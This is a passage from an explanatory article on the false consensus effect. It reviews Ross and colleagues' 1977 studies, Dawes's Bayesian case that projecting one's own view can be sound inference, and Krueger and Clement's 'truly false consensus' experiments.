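# Is the false consensus effect rational? Dawes's argument and Krueger's "truly false" consensus

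## The false consensus finding and why it was called an error

In social psychology, the consensus effect is the finding that people who hold a view, or make a choice, give higher estimates of how common it is than people who do not. It is better known as the false consensus effect, the name the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House gave it in 1977. The word "false" adds the claim that people are making an error, and psychologists have argued over that word since the late 1980s.

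Both sides agree that people use themselves as a guide to others. Psychologists call this social projection, a term that doesn't imply the practice is either justified or mistaken. Stephen Hoch and Robyn Dawes argued that it is largely justified, because a person who knows little about a population should treat her own answer as evidence about it. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, replied that people project well beyond what such evidence supports.

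### The sandwich board

Ross, Greene and House (1977) reported four studies in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In the last, they made a real and mildly embarrassing request of 80 Stanford undergraduates who had volunteered for an experiment on "communication techniques". The experimenter said he was studying how people respond to a message on a sandwich board, a pair of placards worn front and back. He asked each student to wear one around campus for 30 minutes and keep a tally of the remarks they got. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half the students and "Repent" for the other half. Students could refuse without losing course credit, though refusing meant disappointing the experimenter.

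Each student privately ticked a box to agree or refuse. Researchers call this answer the student's endorsement. The student then gave a consensus estimate, a guess at the percentage of participants who would agree.

With the "Repent" board, 20 of 40 students agreed. On average they estimated compliance at 63.5%, while the 20 who refused estimated it at 23.3%, a gap of 40 points between students at the same university who had heard the same request. With the "Eat at Joe's" board, 28 of 40 agreed, and the averages were 60.8% and 43.3%. This gap of 17.5 points is of borderline statistical significance, so quoting only the "Repent" figures leaves out the weaker half of the results. But when 104 other students read about the request and said what they would do, "Eat at Joe's" gave the slightly larger gap (33 points against 29), so the wording on the board probably matters little.

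The same pattern appeared in a questionnaire study with 320 students, each of whom read one of four short stories. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks a shopper whether she likes the store. She praises the meat and the prices, and he then tells her that a crew has filmed her and asks her to sign a release for a television commercial. In another, a professor lets the class vote between individual term papers and papers by teams of three who share a grade. In a third, the police correctly catch a driver speeding, but the ticket gets the details of the offence wrong, and he can pay $20 by mail or contest the charge in court. The students first estimated what their peers would do, then gave their own choice. The table shows three of these stories alongside the two real requests.

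| Choice (figures from Ross and colleagues) | Participants who made it | Mean estimate by those who made it | Mean estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the supermarket's release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Vote for individual papers | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay the speeding fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real request) | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Wear "Repent" (real request) | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |

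The fourth story, about a referendum on the space program, produced a gap of only nine points. In a further study, 80 students described themselves on 34 usable items, from shyness to a taste for brown bread, and estimated how "college students in general" would divide. The estimates differed in the predicted direction on 32 items, but many of the differences were small. Supporters of women's liberation thought 57% of students supported it, while the rest thought 33% did. On everyday habits such as watching television or playing tennis, the groups' estimates barely differed.

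These findings are correlational, since nobody randomly assigned students to agree or refuse. Ross and colleagues concede that some students might have agreed because they expected most others to wear the board. They were also interested in how estimates of what is common affect judgments of character. People tend to see an unusual act as a sign of character and a common one as a response to the situation. Students who refused to wear the board drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who agreed than about someone who refused, while students who agreed saw little difference between the two. If estimates of what is normal are biased, judgments of other people's characters will be biased too, so it matters a good deal whether these estimates should be called biased.

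### What the standard test compares

The test in these studies, which most later researchers adopted, compares estimates of the percentage of people who endorse an item. The effect is present if the average estimate is higher among people who endorse the item than among people who do not. The calculation does not use actual consensus, the percentage of the population that endorses the item.

Ross and colleagues said explicitly that their thesis was relative. In their example, a tightrope walker knows that few people would follow him onto the wire. The thesis requires only that he think his choice is less unusual than people on the ground think it is.

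Setting estimates against actual consensus is a different exercise, and it can give a different answer. The students who agreed to wear "Eat at Joe's" guessed that 61% would do so, when 70% did. They *under*estimated the support for their own choice, and the item still shows a consensus effect because the refusers guessed lower yet. The students who preferred individual term papers made the same kind of mistake, guessing 67% when the figure was 80%. In the four rows of the table that have a majority and a minority, the minority overestimated its own side every time, most dramatically in the case of the 20% who wanted group papers and thought that 54% of their peers did too. The majority overestimated its own side only in the supermarket story. (Participants' own choices are a rough stand-in for actual consensus, with 40 or 80 people to a row, but the differences are large enough to make the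 point.)

Brian Mullen and colleagues, who reviewed the research in 1985, were blunt about this. The hypothesis, they wrote, has "no direct bearing" on whether people guess too high, too low or exactly right about how many others act as they do. (Other authors later credited the line to a different review; *Correction to Footnote 9/10*, a note on the University of Warwick's website, gives it back to Mullen's group.)

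Popular accounts tend to confuse the two comparisons. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, define the effect as overestimating how far other people share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviors. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) illustrates it with a sample of college students in which 30% believed in technologically capable aliens, and those believers thought that about 60% of their peers agreed. Those believers clearly overestimated agreement, but an item can pass the standard test even if its endorsers do not. Even Ross and colleagues confused the two when they described their questionnaire study as showing that people "overestimate the degree of consensus enjoyed by their own behavioral choices". Their test cannot establish this, and their own term-paper figures contradict it for the majority.

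The test is also somewhat sensitive to how the researcher words the question. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, asked 104 people about ten characteristics, such as smoking or belief in God. Some estimated the share of people who have the characteristic, some the share who lack it, and some both. The two formats that researchers normally use gave similar consensus effects. But when the comparison used only each group's estimate of its own size, the effect sometimes reversed, and people appeared to think their group was smaller than the other group thought it was. Galesic and colleagues argue that this happens because people fail to recall everyone in the category they are asked about, and so underestimate its size.

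### How large the effect is, and what might cause it

The finding is robust, at least with the usual formats. In 1985, Mullen's group pooled earlier results in a meta-analysis covering 23 studies and 115 separate tests. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, give the meta-analysis's overall effect size as a correlation of .31 between a person's own position and their estimate, which psychologists call moderate. For two groups of equal size, the average endorser's estimate would be about two thirds of a standard deviation higher than the average non-endorser's, so the two groups' estimates differ clearly but overlap a good deal.

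According to Krueger and Clement's summary of the meta-analysis, the effect was smaller when people judged many items, made estimates for a very broad population, or gave their own answer before the estimate. The last result is evidence against the explanation that people commit to an answer and then exaggerate the support for it. Zubrod and colleagues point out that, if this were so, the effect should be larger when the choice comes first, and Mullen's group found no sign of this.

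Klein and colleagues also reran two of the 1977 stories with samples many times larger than the originals. Among the 7,205 people who read the supermarket story, those who would sign the release estimated that 69% of others would sign, while those who would not sign estimated 43%. For the speeding ticket story, which 7,827 people read, the two groups' estimates were 72% and 49%. Both gaps are wider than those found at Stanford. Several other published effects shrank to almost nothing in the same project.

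By 1987, when Gary Marks and Norman Miller reviewed the field, psychologists had proposed several causes of the effect. Galesic and colleagues list the main ones. People mix with others like themselves, so they generalize from a lopsided sample. Their own position is on their mind, which makes support for it seem stronger. They assume that the circumstances that influenced them will influence others the same way. They also find it comforting to believe that others agree with them. Ross and colleagues had added a subtler mechanism, in which people fill in missing details. Someone who pictures the supermarket's film crew as pleasant and professional will expect to sign the release and expect others to sign it too, because both guesses rest on the same imagined scene.

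Not all of these causes involve bad reasoning. Wanting others to share one's view is a poor reason to raise an estimate, but a person whose friends are like them has skewed evidence, and could reason carefully from it and still be wrong. So psychologists could not show that the effect deserved the name "false" by listing its causes. They needed an argument about what the estimates should have been.

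### The argument behind the word "false"

Krueger and Clement reconstruct that argument in two steps. First, a person's own response is only a single case. Someone who has other information about a population, such as from years of living among its members, learns very little from one more case, even her own, and so she should ignore it. Second, only one percentage of students would really wear the "Repent" board, so the two groups' average estimates of 63.5% and 23.3% cannot both be right. If everyone had ignored their own choice, the groups would have had no reason to differ, and their averages would have been the same. They differed, so people must have wrongly given weight to their own choices.

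This argument goes wrong when it infers faulty reasoning from a wrong estimate, although the standard test looks well suited to it because the test detects exactly the difference that should not be there. An example with an urn makes the problem easier to see.

Suppose an urn holds 100 chips, some red and some blue, in unknown proportions. A person's prior is what she believes about the mix before drawing any chips. She might think every mix equally likely, or have some reason to expect mostly red. The chips she draws are her sample, and her posterior is what she believes after taking the sample into account. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, determines what the posterior should be given the prior and the sample.

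Suppose two people with the same prior each draw one chip without seeing the other's. If one gets blue and the other red, the first should give a higher estimate of the share of blue chips. The urn has only one composition, so at least one of them is wrong, but neither has mishandled the evidence. They differ because they saw different chips. Krueger and Clement, who argue against the innocent reading of the effect, concede the same point with the example of a woman who enjoys Bergman films and her partner, who does not. If her own taste is evidence about moviegoers, as a blue chip is evidence about the urn, she may be entitled to think Bergman more popular than he does.

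The urn also shows that the first step of the argument assumes a student already knows a lot about her peers. One more chip should hardly change an estimate based on 20 draws, but the first chip drawn is all the evidence there is. Whether a student's own choice deserves almost no weight therefore depends on how much else she knows, which the 1977 studies did not measure. A Stanford undergraduate had presumably never seen figures on how many of her classmates would walk around wearing a sign that said "Repent". She had watched many of them respond to awkward requests, but we don't know how many draws that experience is equivalent to.

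Dawes objected, according to Engelmann and Strobel's summary in *The False Consensus Effect* (2004), that one's own decision is as informative as that of any other randomly selected person, and that the effect is false only when people give their own decision too much weight. Krueger and Clement accept that projection can be sound in principle but maintain that people overdo it. All three accept the 1977 data but disagree with the 1977 paper about whether a difference between endorsers' and non-endorsers' estimates shows faulty reasoning.

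## The case that projecting one's own view is sound inference

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that correct reasoning should produce a gap between endorsers and non-endorsers. He made this argument in *Statistical criteria for establishing a truly false consensus effect* (1989) and *The potential non-falsity of the false consensus effect* (1990), and repeated it for readers outside his field in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999). Krueger and Clement set out the calculation from the 1989 paper before disputing what it implies about real people.

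In their account, each of the 101 possible mixes in the urn of 100 chips is equally likely. Before drawing anything, a person should estimate the share of blue chips at 50%, the average over all the mixes. Then she draws a blue chip. By Bayes's rule, she multiplies the probability of each mix by its share of blue chips and divides by 0.5, the overall chance of drawing blue. The mix with 80 blue chips rises from a probability of 0.0099 to 0.0158, and the mix with no blue chips drops to zero. Averaged over the mixes with these new probabilities, her estimate of the share of blue chips becomes 67%.

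The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, is a shortcut to the same answer. If k of n draws are blue, the estimate should be (k + 1)/(n + 2). One blue chip raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, or 17 percentage points, while one red chip lowers it to 1/3. A second blue chip would raise the estimate only 8 more points, to 3/4, and a third only 5 more, to 4/5.

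The same reasoning applies when a student's own answer takes the place of the chip. A student who has no idea how many of her peers would wear the sandwich board should estimate 67% if she would wear it herself and 33% if she would not. Two students who disagree should therefore give estimates 33 points apart, even though they can't both be right.

The gaps at Stanford were 40 points for "Repent" and 17.5 for "Eat at Joe's". Across the two boards, the average estimate was 62% among students who agreed and 33% among those who refused, which is close to the benchmark. (Dawes quotes 62% and 29% for the "Repent" board alone, but these are nearer to the averages for both boards.) The benchmark also explains which groups guessed too high or too low. If everyone puts their own side at 67%, every minority will overestimate itself and any majority larger than 67% will underestimate itself, as the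 students who preferred individual term papers did.

### How large a gap is warranted

All of this assumes that the student begins in complete ignorance. A more general formula shows how the answer changes if she doesn't. Let p be the share of the population that would say yes. She doesn't know p, but her prior gives it an average value, m, and a variance, Var(p), which is larger the less sure she is. Her own yes makes each possible value of p more credible in proportion to its size, so her estimate should rise to m + Var(p)/m. After a no, it should fall to m − Var(p)/(1 − m). The difference between the two is the warranted gap:

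warranted gap = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

For the urn in which every mix is equally likely, the variance is about 1/12 and m is 1/2, so the gap is 1/3, as before. If she were certain of p, the variance would be zero and her own answer should make no difference to her estimate.

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a share with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, work roughly like counts of the yes and no answers a person has already seen. The average is a/(a + b), and a = b = 1 represents complete ignorance. With any Beta prior, a person who counts her own answer as one observation will estimate the share of yes answers to be 1/(a + b + 1) higher if she answered yes than if she answered no. If she also learns how n other people answered, this gap becomes 1/(a + b + n + 1), whatever those people said.

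A student with a = 6 and b = 14 expects 30% of her peers to wear the board, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so a figure below 20% or above 40% would surprise her a little. She is fairly well informed, though far from an expert. She should estimate 33% if she would wear the board herself and 29% if she would not, a warranted gap of just under 5 points.

The next table shows how quickly the gap shrinks for people who start from an average of 50%.

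| Prior knowledge (a + b) | Correct estimate after own yes | Correct estimate after own no | Warranted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (complete ignorance) | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | 9 points |
| 20 | 52% | 48% | 5 points |
| 100 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 point |

Gaps of around 20 points, like those for the term papers and the speeding fine, are right for somebody whose prior knowledge amounts to about four answers, but four times too large for somebody whose prior knowledge amounts to 20. We can't tell from the 1977 studies which of these describes the students who took part.

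A gap of 40 points is harder to justify. It requires a + b = 1.5, meaning the person thinks extreme percentages are more likely than middling ones. That might be reasonable for an odd request like "Repent", since a student could suspect that nearly everyone would agree or nearly everyone would refuse. It is less reasonable for groceries. In *You know what's on our shopping list*, Nelson (2014) reports a survey in which 397 people said whether they had bought each of 18 supermarket products on a shopping trip and estimated the percentage of other respondents who had. Buyers of laundry detergent guessed 69%, non-buyers guessed 29%, and the true figure was 42%. These guesses differed by more than complete ignorance would allow, though they should have differed by much less, because adults have a good deal of experience of how often people need detergent.

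Buyers gave higher estimates than non-buyers for all 18 products. Yet when Nelson averaged everyone's estimates for each product, the averages correlated at .95 with the true percentages. This is a limited defence of projection, because projection helps the average track the truth even when individuals project too much. A product with more buyers has more people giving the high estimate, which raises its average.

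### What projection does for accuracy

A person who wants to be accurate can also decide whether to use her own answer by comparing the errors she'd make with it and without it. Under complete ignorance, always guessing 50% gives an expected squared error of 1/12. If she instead guesses 67% or 33%, according to her own answer, the error falls to 1/18, a third less. Her typical miss shrinks from about 29 percentage points to about 24, so she is still often far off, but she has improved her guess without asking anyone else. In general, using her own answer correctly removes a share of the expected squared error equal to the warranted gap. For the student with 20 answers' worth of knowledge, that share is less than 5%.

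Dawes demonstrated the gain with a made-up population of three people and two questionnaire items. One person endorses "I feel that my ideas may turn into insects" and the other two endorse "I look out for my rights". Suppose they know that one item has 1/3 support and the other 2/3, but not which is which. If they guess 1/2 for both items, each guess has a squared error of 1/36. But the odds are 2 to 1 that an item a person endorses is the popular one, so her best estimate of its support is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. For an item she rejects, it is 4/9. These estimates reduce the average squared error from 1/36 (about 0.028) to 2/81 (about 0.025).

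The benefit isn't spread evenly. Two of the three people are in the majority on both items, and their squared error falls to 1/81. The third has ideas about turning into insects and doesn't look out for his rights, and his error rises to 4/81. He would have been more accurate ignoring his own answers, but he had no way of knowing that.

Critics had also pointed out that when people misjudge how many people endorse an item, they tend to err toward their own response. Dawes replied that estimates from any unbiased sample err toward that sample. If you weigh five students to estimate the average weight at a college, and they happen to be heavy, your estimate will be too high. In his three-person population, people who endorse either item always guess 1/9 higher than people who don't, so the errors on any single item lean the way the critics described. Across both items, however, the errors people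 make when they endorse average exactly zero, and so do the errors they make when they don't. A lean toward one's own response is therefore a sign of bad reasoning if it persists across many items, but not if it appears within a single item.

According to Dawes, many colleagues accepted the example but said it did not extend to large populations. In a group of three, they said, each person's answer helps determine the percentage she is estimating, while in a large population one answer should carry no weight. Dawes replied that if one draw from a large population should leave beliefs unchanged, so should every later draw, and even a sample of 100,000 would have no effect. This argument establishes that one's own answer deserves some weight, but not how much, so even a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the estimate would satisfy it.

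By the same mathematics, a person can give her own answer somewhat too much weight and still estimate more accurately than if she ignored it. Her accuracy is best when the gap between her yes-estimate and no-estimate equals the warranted gap, and she keeps some benefit as long as her gap is less than twice that size. Under complete ignorance, she would lose all the benefit only once her estimates were as far apart as 83% and 17%. For the student who expected 30% give or take 10, though, the limit is a gap of about 10 points. If her two estimates were 30 points apart, her typical error would be 15 points, compared with 10 if she ignored her own answer.

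A simpler reason projection tends to help is that most people are, by definition, in the majority on most questions. Krueger and Clement illustrate this with four film actors. 70% of moviegoers like each of the first two, and only 30% like each of the other two. If tastes in the four are unrelated, 24% of moviegoers will share the majority view of every actor, and fewer than 1% will be in the minority on all four. Krueger and Clement measure how representative a person is by the correlation between her own answers and actual consensus across the items, which they call self-validity. It is positive for 65% of these moviegoers and negative for only 8%. For the rest it is zero, or undefined because they like all four actors or none. Nearly everyone is in the minority on something, but a person who can't tell which items those are should assume on each item that she is in the majority.

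### Tests with real predictions

Before Dawes published his argument, Stephen Hoch (1987) asked in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* whether people would be more accurate if they projected less. He had people predict the attitudes of one of three targets: the average married American consumer, their average graduate school peer, or their own spouse. He then modeled how much weight each person should have given to their own position, compared with whatever else they knew about the target. This is a better test than comparing endorsers with non-endorsers, because it compares the weights people used with the weights that would have made their predictions most accurate.

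People assumed a lot of agreement, yet 65% of them could have been more accurate by relying *more* on their own positions. The results varied greatly with the target. Of those predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting peers and 24% of those predicting spouses. The 65% figure therefore depends heavily on Hoch's choice of targets. If he had asked only about consumers, he would probably have reported that most people project too much.

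Some people who overestimated agreement would still have predicted more accurately if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Hoch attributes this to their trouble finding other useful information about the target and applying it consistently, which made even a guide as crude as their own position worth more weight than they gave it.

Dawes and Mulford (1996) found something similar in *The False Consensus Effect and Overconfidence*. Students in Oregon guessed how the majority of Berkeley students had answered selected yes-or-no items from a personality inventory. They tended to be right when they guessed that the majority agreed with them, but Dawes reports that they had "no accuracy whatsoever" when they guessed that it disagreed. Their reasons for expecting Berkeley students to differ on those items didn't help them guess correctly.

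The students who assumed more similarity were also more accurate overall. This relationship held after Dawes and Mulford controlled for how well each student's answers matched Berkeley's, so having more typical answers does not fully explain it. The correlation between assumed similarity and accuracy was positive whether they compared different people on the same item, different items for the same person, or everything together.

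This is good evidence that projection helps, contrary to the older view that people would do better without it. It is much weaker evidence on whether people project the right amount. The students only had to name the majority answer, so a student who believed that 80% of Berkeley students agreed with her would be correct even if the figure was 55%. A positive correlation between projection and accuracy doesn't rule out excessive projection either, because a person can give her own answer far too much weight and still be more accurate than someone who ignores it. Dawes and Mulford describe their findings as "not definitive".

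### Beliefs about what others believe

If a person's own inclination is evidence about what others will do, it is also evidence about what others expect that person to do. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, credits Dawes with the basic idea and adds this step. He imagines two tourists in a foreign country who must each choose between two unfamiliar foods. One tourist, drawn to food A, reasons that the other is probably like him and will want A too, so she probably expects him to choose it.

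In his model the world is in one of two equally likely states. Each person gets a private signal, such as a liking for A, that matches the state with probability p, where p is more than 1/2, and acts on it. Someone who gets a signal should assign probability q = p² + (1 − p)² to another person having the same one. That person should also expect the other to assign, on average, probability q² + (1 − q)² to what that person did. If p is 0.8, q is 0.68 and the second probability is about 0.56. The probability falls at each step but always stays above one half.

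The result matters to economists who study whether people act on what they think others expect of them. If they find that people who share money believe others expect them to share, they can't conclude from that alone that the belief caused the sharing. In Vanberg's model, actions and beliefs about others' expectations are perfectly correlated even though nobody's action depends on those beliefs. Changing the experiment's conditions may not settle the question either. If a change directly makes some people prefer one action, everyone who notices it will also revise their beliefs about what others will do and expect, and the revised beliefs will look like the cause.

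Vanberg concludes that the false consensus effect "does not represent a psychological bias", but his model supports only the narrower claim that a correlation between choices and beliefs can arise without bias. The model doesn't predict how large the correlation should be in a given experiment, so it can't show that people who display it are reasoning well.

### When is a person like a chip from the urn?

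The argument depends on a person's own answer resembling a random draw from the population she is judging. One objection is that nobody draws herself at random. Dawes accepts this but asks why a student's own choice should be more or less informative about Stanford students than the choice of the student before her. We would expect her to revise her estimate after learning what that student chose, so she should give her own choice the same weight unless she has reason to think herself more or less typical.

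Sometimes a person has reason to think that her own response is a poor guide to other people's. The tightrope walker of the 1977 paper knows that he is unusual, and a student who refuses the sandwich board because she has a sprained ankle has learned almost nothing about her classmates. A person may also belong to a different population from the one she is predicting. According to Dawes, consumers in Hoch's research gave their own responses too little weight when they predicted a consumer survey, but MBA students did not, and the MBA students' responses were negatively related to the consumers'. The Oregon students were not at Berkeley either, but they were similar enough to the students there for their own answers to be useful. Vanberg's condition that everyone's traits come from the same unknown distribution has to hold at least approximately. Whether it does depends on the two groups,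 and a person may easily misjudge it.

The other premise is that she knows little else about the population. Krueger and Clement accept that many social judgments come close to this, since people often have only a few observations and find a wide range of percentages plausible. They describe the equal-probability prior as the most cautious assumption for someone who is completely uncertain. But this prior justifies more projection than most people's knowledge does, because for most people on most topics the true a + b must be greater than 2. To find the warranted gap, a researcher has to find out what people already know, or give them so much information about others' answers that their earlier knowledge hardly matters.

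Even then, it isn't obvious which knowledge should count. People have seen far more of their spouses and fellow students than of the average American consumer, so by the formula their own answers should matter less when they predict the people close to them. But Hoch found that these were the cases in which they projected too little. An ideal reasoner with the same experience might have had little use for her own answer, but Hoch's participants couldn't use that experience well and would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own answers.

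## Krueger and Clement's case that people project too much

Krueger and Clement accept that someone who can't tell which of her views are unusual should treat all of them as common, so they don't count every gap between endorsers and non-endorsers as a mistake. But they claim that people project more than this reasoning justifies. They also claim that people aren't reasoning statistically at all, so projection is roughly the right size only by luck. They needed a way to measure excess projection to test the first claim. To test the second, they gave people information that should shrink the gap and checked whether it did.

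### The truly false consensus effect

One item can't show that somebody projects too much, because even a sensible estimate of consensus tends to err toward the estimator's own answer. Krueger and Clement therefore use many items per person. For each item, they record whether she endorses it (1 for yes, 0 for no) and subtract the actual consensus from her estimate of it. The correlation between the endorsements and these differences is the truly false consensus effect, or TFCE. It is positive if she overestimates consensus for the items she endorses relative to the items she rejects.

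Their illustration again uses the four film actors. Suppose a moviegoer likes A, B and C and dislikes D. The table shows two sets of estimates she might give, one bold and one cautious.

| Actor | Her view | Actual consensus | Bold estimate | Error | Cautious estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Likes | 70% | 80% | +10 | 60% | −10 |
| B | Likes | 70% | 80% | +10 | 60% | −10 |
| C | Likes | 30% | 80% | +50 | 60% | +30 |
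| D | Dislikes | 30% | 20% | −10 | 40% | +10 |

Both sets of estimates put the actors in the same order, so both correlate perfectly with her own tastes and at .58 with actual consensus. But the TFCE is +.66 for the bold estimates and −.17 for the cautious ones. The actors she likes have 57% support on average and the one she dislikes has 30%, so estimates 27 points apart would give a TFCE of zero. The bold estimates are 60 points apart, which overstates the difference, and the cautious ones are 20 points apart, which slightly understates it.

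A person who reasons correctly won't score exactly zero, because she may be more or less typical than she had reason to expect. But the average over many people and items should be close to zero. Her correct estimate for an item she endorses is the average support for items that look the same to her, so her overestimates and underestimates of endorsed items cancel out, and so do those of rejected items. Dawes's three-person population had this property. The errors cancel out only if the items are a fair sample of the kind her beliefs are about, and the people making the estimates are a fair sample of the population they are judging.

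Krueger had first tried the measure with J. S. Zeiger in *Social Categorization and the Truly False Consensus Effect* (1993). They used statements such as "I like to flirt" from the MMPI-2, a long personality inventory. The average TFCE was positive when people judged the general population or their own gender, but not when they judged the other gender. Krueger and Clement see two possible explanations. People might deliberately generalize from themselves to groups they belong to, but overdo it, or they might assume without much thought that members of their own group are like them.

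### Forty statements about oneself

To separate these readings, Krueger and Clement tried to get people to stop projecting. At Brown University, 122 undergraduates saw 40 MMPI-2 statements on a computer, such as "I like poetry" and "I have no fear of spiders". They agreed or disagreed with each statement, later rated how socially desirable it was to agree, and then estimated the percentage of people who would agree. One group first read a short warning that people who agree with a statement usually overestimate this percentage and people who disagree usually underestimate it. A second group saw the actual percentage after each estimate. A third got both the warning and the feedback, and a fourth got neither.

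On all 40 statements, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed. The correlation between a student's own answers and estimates averaged .35, and the TFCE averaged .16. Neither the warning nor the feedback reduced either figure significantly. In the group that saw the actual percentages without a warning, 90% of students had a positive TFCE. Krueger and Clement also checked whether students were agreeing with flattering statements and assuming that others would too, but controlling for desirability made little difference.

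Feedback did reduce the average error in students' estimates, which was about 22 points without it and about 19 with it. Students who saw the percentages learned that their guesses were too extreme and moved them toward the middle, but still skewed them toward their own answers.

Two other results favor Dawes and Hoch. First, projection supplied nearly all of the little accuracy the students' estimates had. The estimates' average correlation with actual consensus was only .07, and it fell to .01 once Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers. Second, the TFCE was weakest, at .12, among students who received neither warning nor feedback, the only group in which it was not statistically significant. These students were the closest to people making estimates in ordinary life, although with only about 30 of them the test was not very sensitive.

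The students were, however, bad at judging when to project. Someone whose answers match the population's should rely on them more than someone whose answers don't, yet self-validity and projection were unrelated (correlation .003). The least representative students therefore had the largest TFCE. They may not have been able to do better, because a correlation calculated from 40 statements is uncertain by about .16 in either direction. Even a student who carefully compared her answers with the feedback would have had trouble telling whether she was typical.

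### What else can produce a positive TFCE

Krueger and Clement left out statements that more than 80% or fewer than 20% of people endorse, and the students had no way of knowing this. If a student knew only that every percentage lay between 20 and 80, her own answer should make a difference of 12 points to her estimate, not the 33 points that would be justified if she knew nothing about the percentages. A student with reasonable beliefs about statements in general could therefore project too much on these 40.

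Items with lopsided support can push the measure the other way. Latella, McAuley and Rabinowitz (2018), in *Beliefs about Vaccinations*, surveyed 58 students and faculty at a medical school and 177 members of the public about 20 statements on childhood vaccination. The equivalent correlation was −.54 for the medical group and −.29 for the public. They describe this as an illusion of uniqueness, but the format may explain some of it. Roughly nine in ten people agreed with the average pro-vaccination statement, and participants had to estimate agreement as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With support that high, people can guess too low by much more than they can guess too high.

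*Are we over- or under-projecting and how much?* (2004) reports two studies in which measured projection varied with the method and was higher when people estimated the group's answers before giving their own. Krueger and Clement asked for students' own answers first, so the order of their questions, if anything, probably led them to understate projection.

The mismatch between the students and the population is a more serious problem. Brown undergraduates were estimating the answers of adults in general. Krueger and Clement chose this target because earlier research had found smaller consensus effects with broad populations, and they wanted to show that people project even under unfavorable conditions. But the choice also made the students' own answers weaker evidence about that population.

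Krueger and Clement did not calculate how much this matters, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Across the 40 statements, actual consensus averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 16 points, so the warranted-gap formula gives 0.16² / (0.5 × 0.5), or about 10 points. A randomly chosen adult's answer should affect her estimate by this much if she knows the general spread of the percentages but not which statements are popular. Apart from their own answers, the students had almost no idea which statements were popular, so they fit the second condition well.

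The students were not randomly chosen adults, though. A random adult's answers would have correlated with actual consensus at about .32 on these statements, but the students' answers correlated at only .18. At that level, the statements a student endorsed had on average only 6 points more support than those she rejected, so her own answers justified a difference of only 6 points in her estimates of consensus.

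The students' estimates differed by more than that. Students who endorsed a statement gave estimates about 11 points higher than students who didn't. The TFCE instead compares the statements that a single student endorsed and rejected, and by that comparison the difference was about 14 points.

So the students did project too much, by roughly 5 to 8 points. But 4 of those points arise because their answers were weaker evidence about the population than a representative adult's would have been. The other 1 to 4 points would have been unjustified even for a representative adult, but they are within the error of a calculation this crude. Most of the excess seems to come from students treating themselves as typical adults, and rather little from giving a typical answer too much weight. Treating themselves as typical is still a mistake, since a 19-year-old at a selective university might well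 suspect that her views on poetry aren't the country's. But this mistake is about whether her answer is relevant to the population, and Dawes's argument assumes that it is.

### One stranger's answer

A more direct test is to give people somebody else's answer and see whether they treat it like their own. In the second experiment, 97 Brown students responded to one statement, "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and estimated how many people would agree with it. The computer then appeared to pick an earlier participant at random from a database and displayed that person's answer. In reality the experimenters had decided in advance which answer each student would see. The student guessed what estimate this other person would give, and then estimated the percentage again herself. (About half the students guessed the stranger's estimate before making their own first one, which made no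 significant difference.)

If the student and the stranger are both random members of the population, their answers should get the same weight. When they disagree, the final estimate should be about the same whichever of them agreed with the statement. The table gives the average final estimates.

| Final estimate of agreement | Stranger agreed | Stranger disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Student agreed | 71% | 59% |
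| Student disagreed | 47% | 40% |

Students' own answers shifted their estimates by 21.2 points, and the stranger's answer shifted them by 9.5. When the student and the stranger gave different answers, students who agreed with the statement estimated 59% agreement and students who disagreed estimated 47%, although both groups knew of one yes and one no.

Under complete ignorance, each of two answers should shift the estimate by 25 points. By that standard, the students gave their own answer slightly too little weight, at 21.2 points, and the stranger's answer far too little. The difference between the two weights is the evidence of faulty reasoning, because no prior can justify it if both people are random draws.

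Krueger and Clement don't report a test of that difference. Calculated from the statistics they do report, it is a little over twice its standard error, which meets the usual standard of significance in psychology but not the stricter one they set for this experiment. They also describe the stranger's answer as having little effect, partly because that effect missed the stricter standard, though it would have met the usual one.

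Students expected a stranger who agreed with the statement to estimate 66% and one who disagreed to estimate 48%, nearly the same gap as in the students' own estimates. They understood that other people's estimates depend on those people's answers, but this didn't lead them to correct their own estimates. Krueger and Clement conclude that people notice projection in others but miss it in themselves. But a student who thought projection was reasonable would have made the same guesses about the stranger, so the guesses alone don't show that students were unaware of their own projection.

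### Twenty strangers and twenty chips

The third experiment gave students much more information. Krueger and Clement had 222 students at Brown and the University of Rhode Island read about the sandwich board request at Stanford and estimate how many people had agreed to wear the board. The students then imagined meeting one participant by chance and learning that this person had agreed, and they estimated again. They repeated this for three participants and finally for 20, all of whom had agreed. Students also said whether they would have worn the board themselves, half of them before making the estimates and half afterwards.

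At the start, students who would have worn the board gave estimates 19.8 points higher than students who would not. A gap of up to 33 points would be justified if students knew nothing about other people's choices, so these first estimates are no evidence of excessive projection. But according to Krueger and Clement, the gap should have shrunk to about 4.5 points after 20 strangers had all given the same answer. It was still 14.9 points, and the drop was not statistically reliable.

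The result holds even if people start out knowing something about how others answer. An opening gap of 19.8 points is right for someone whose prior knowledge is equivalent to about four people's answers. Learning 20 more answers should have cut her gap to 4 points. She should have reached a gap of 14.9 points after learning only one or two.

Another 97 students did the same task with an urn of 100 red and blue chips. The instructions stated that every mix was equally likely, so the correct estimates are known. Before any draws, students correctly guessed 50% blue. After one blue chip, the estimate should rise to 67%, but three quarters of the students stayed at 50%. After 20 blue chips in a row, they averaged 84%, but the correct figure is 95%. Psychologists call this conservatism, meaning that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough.

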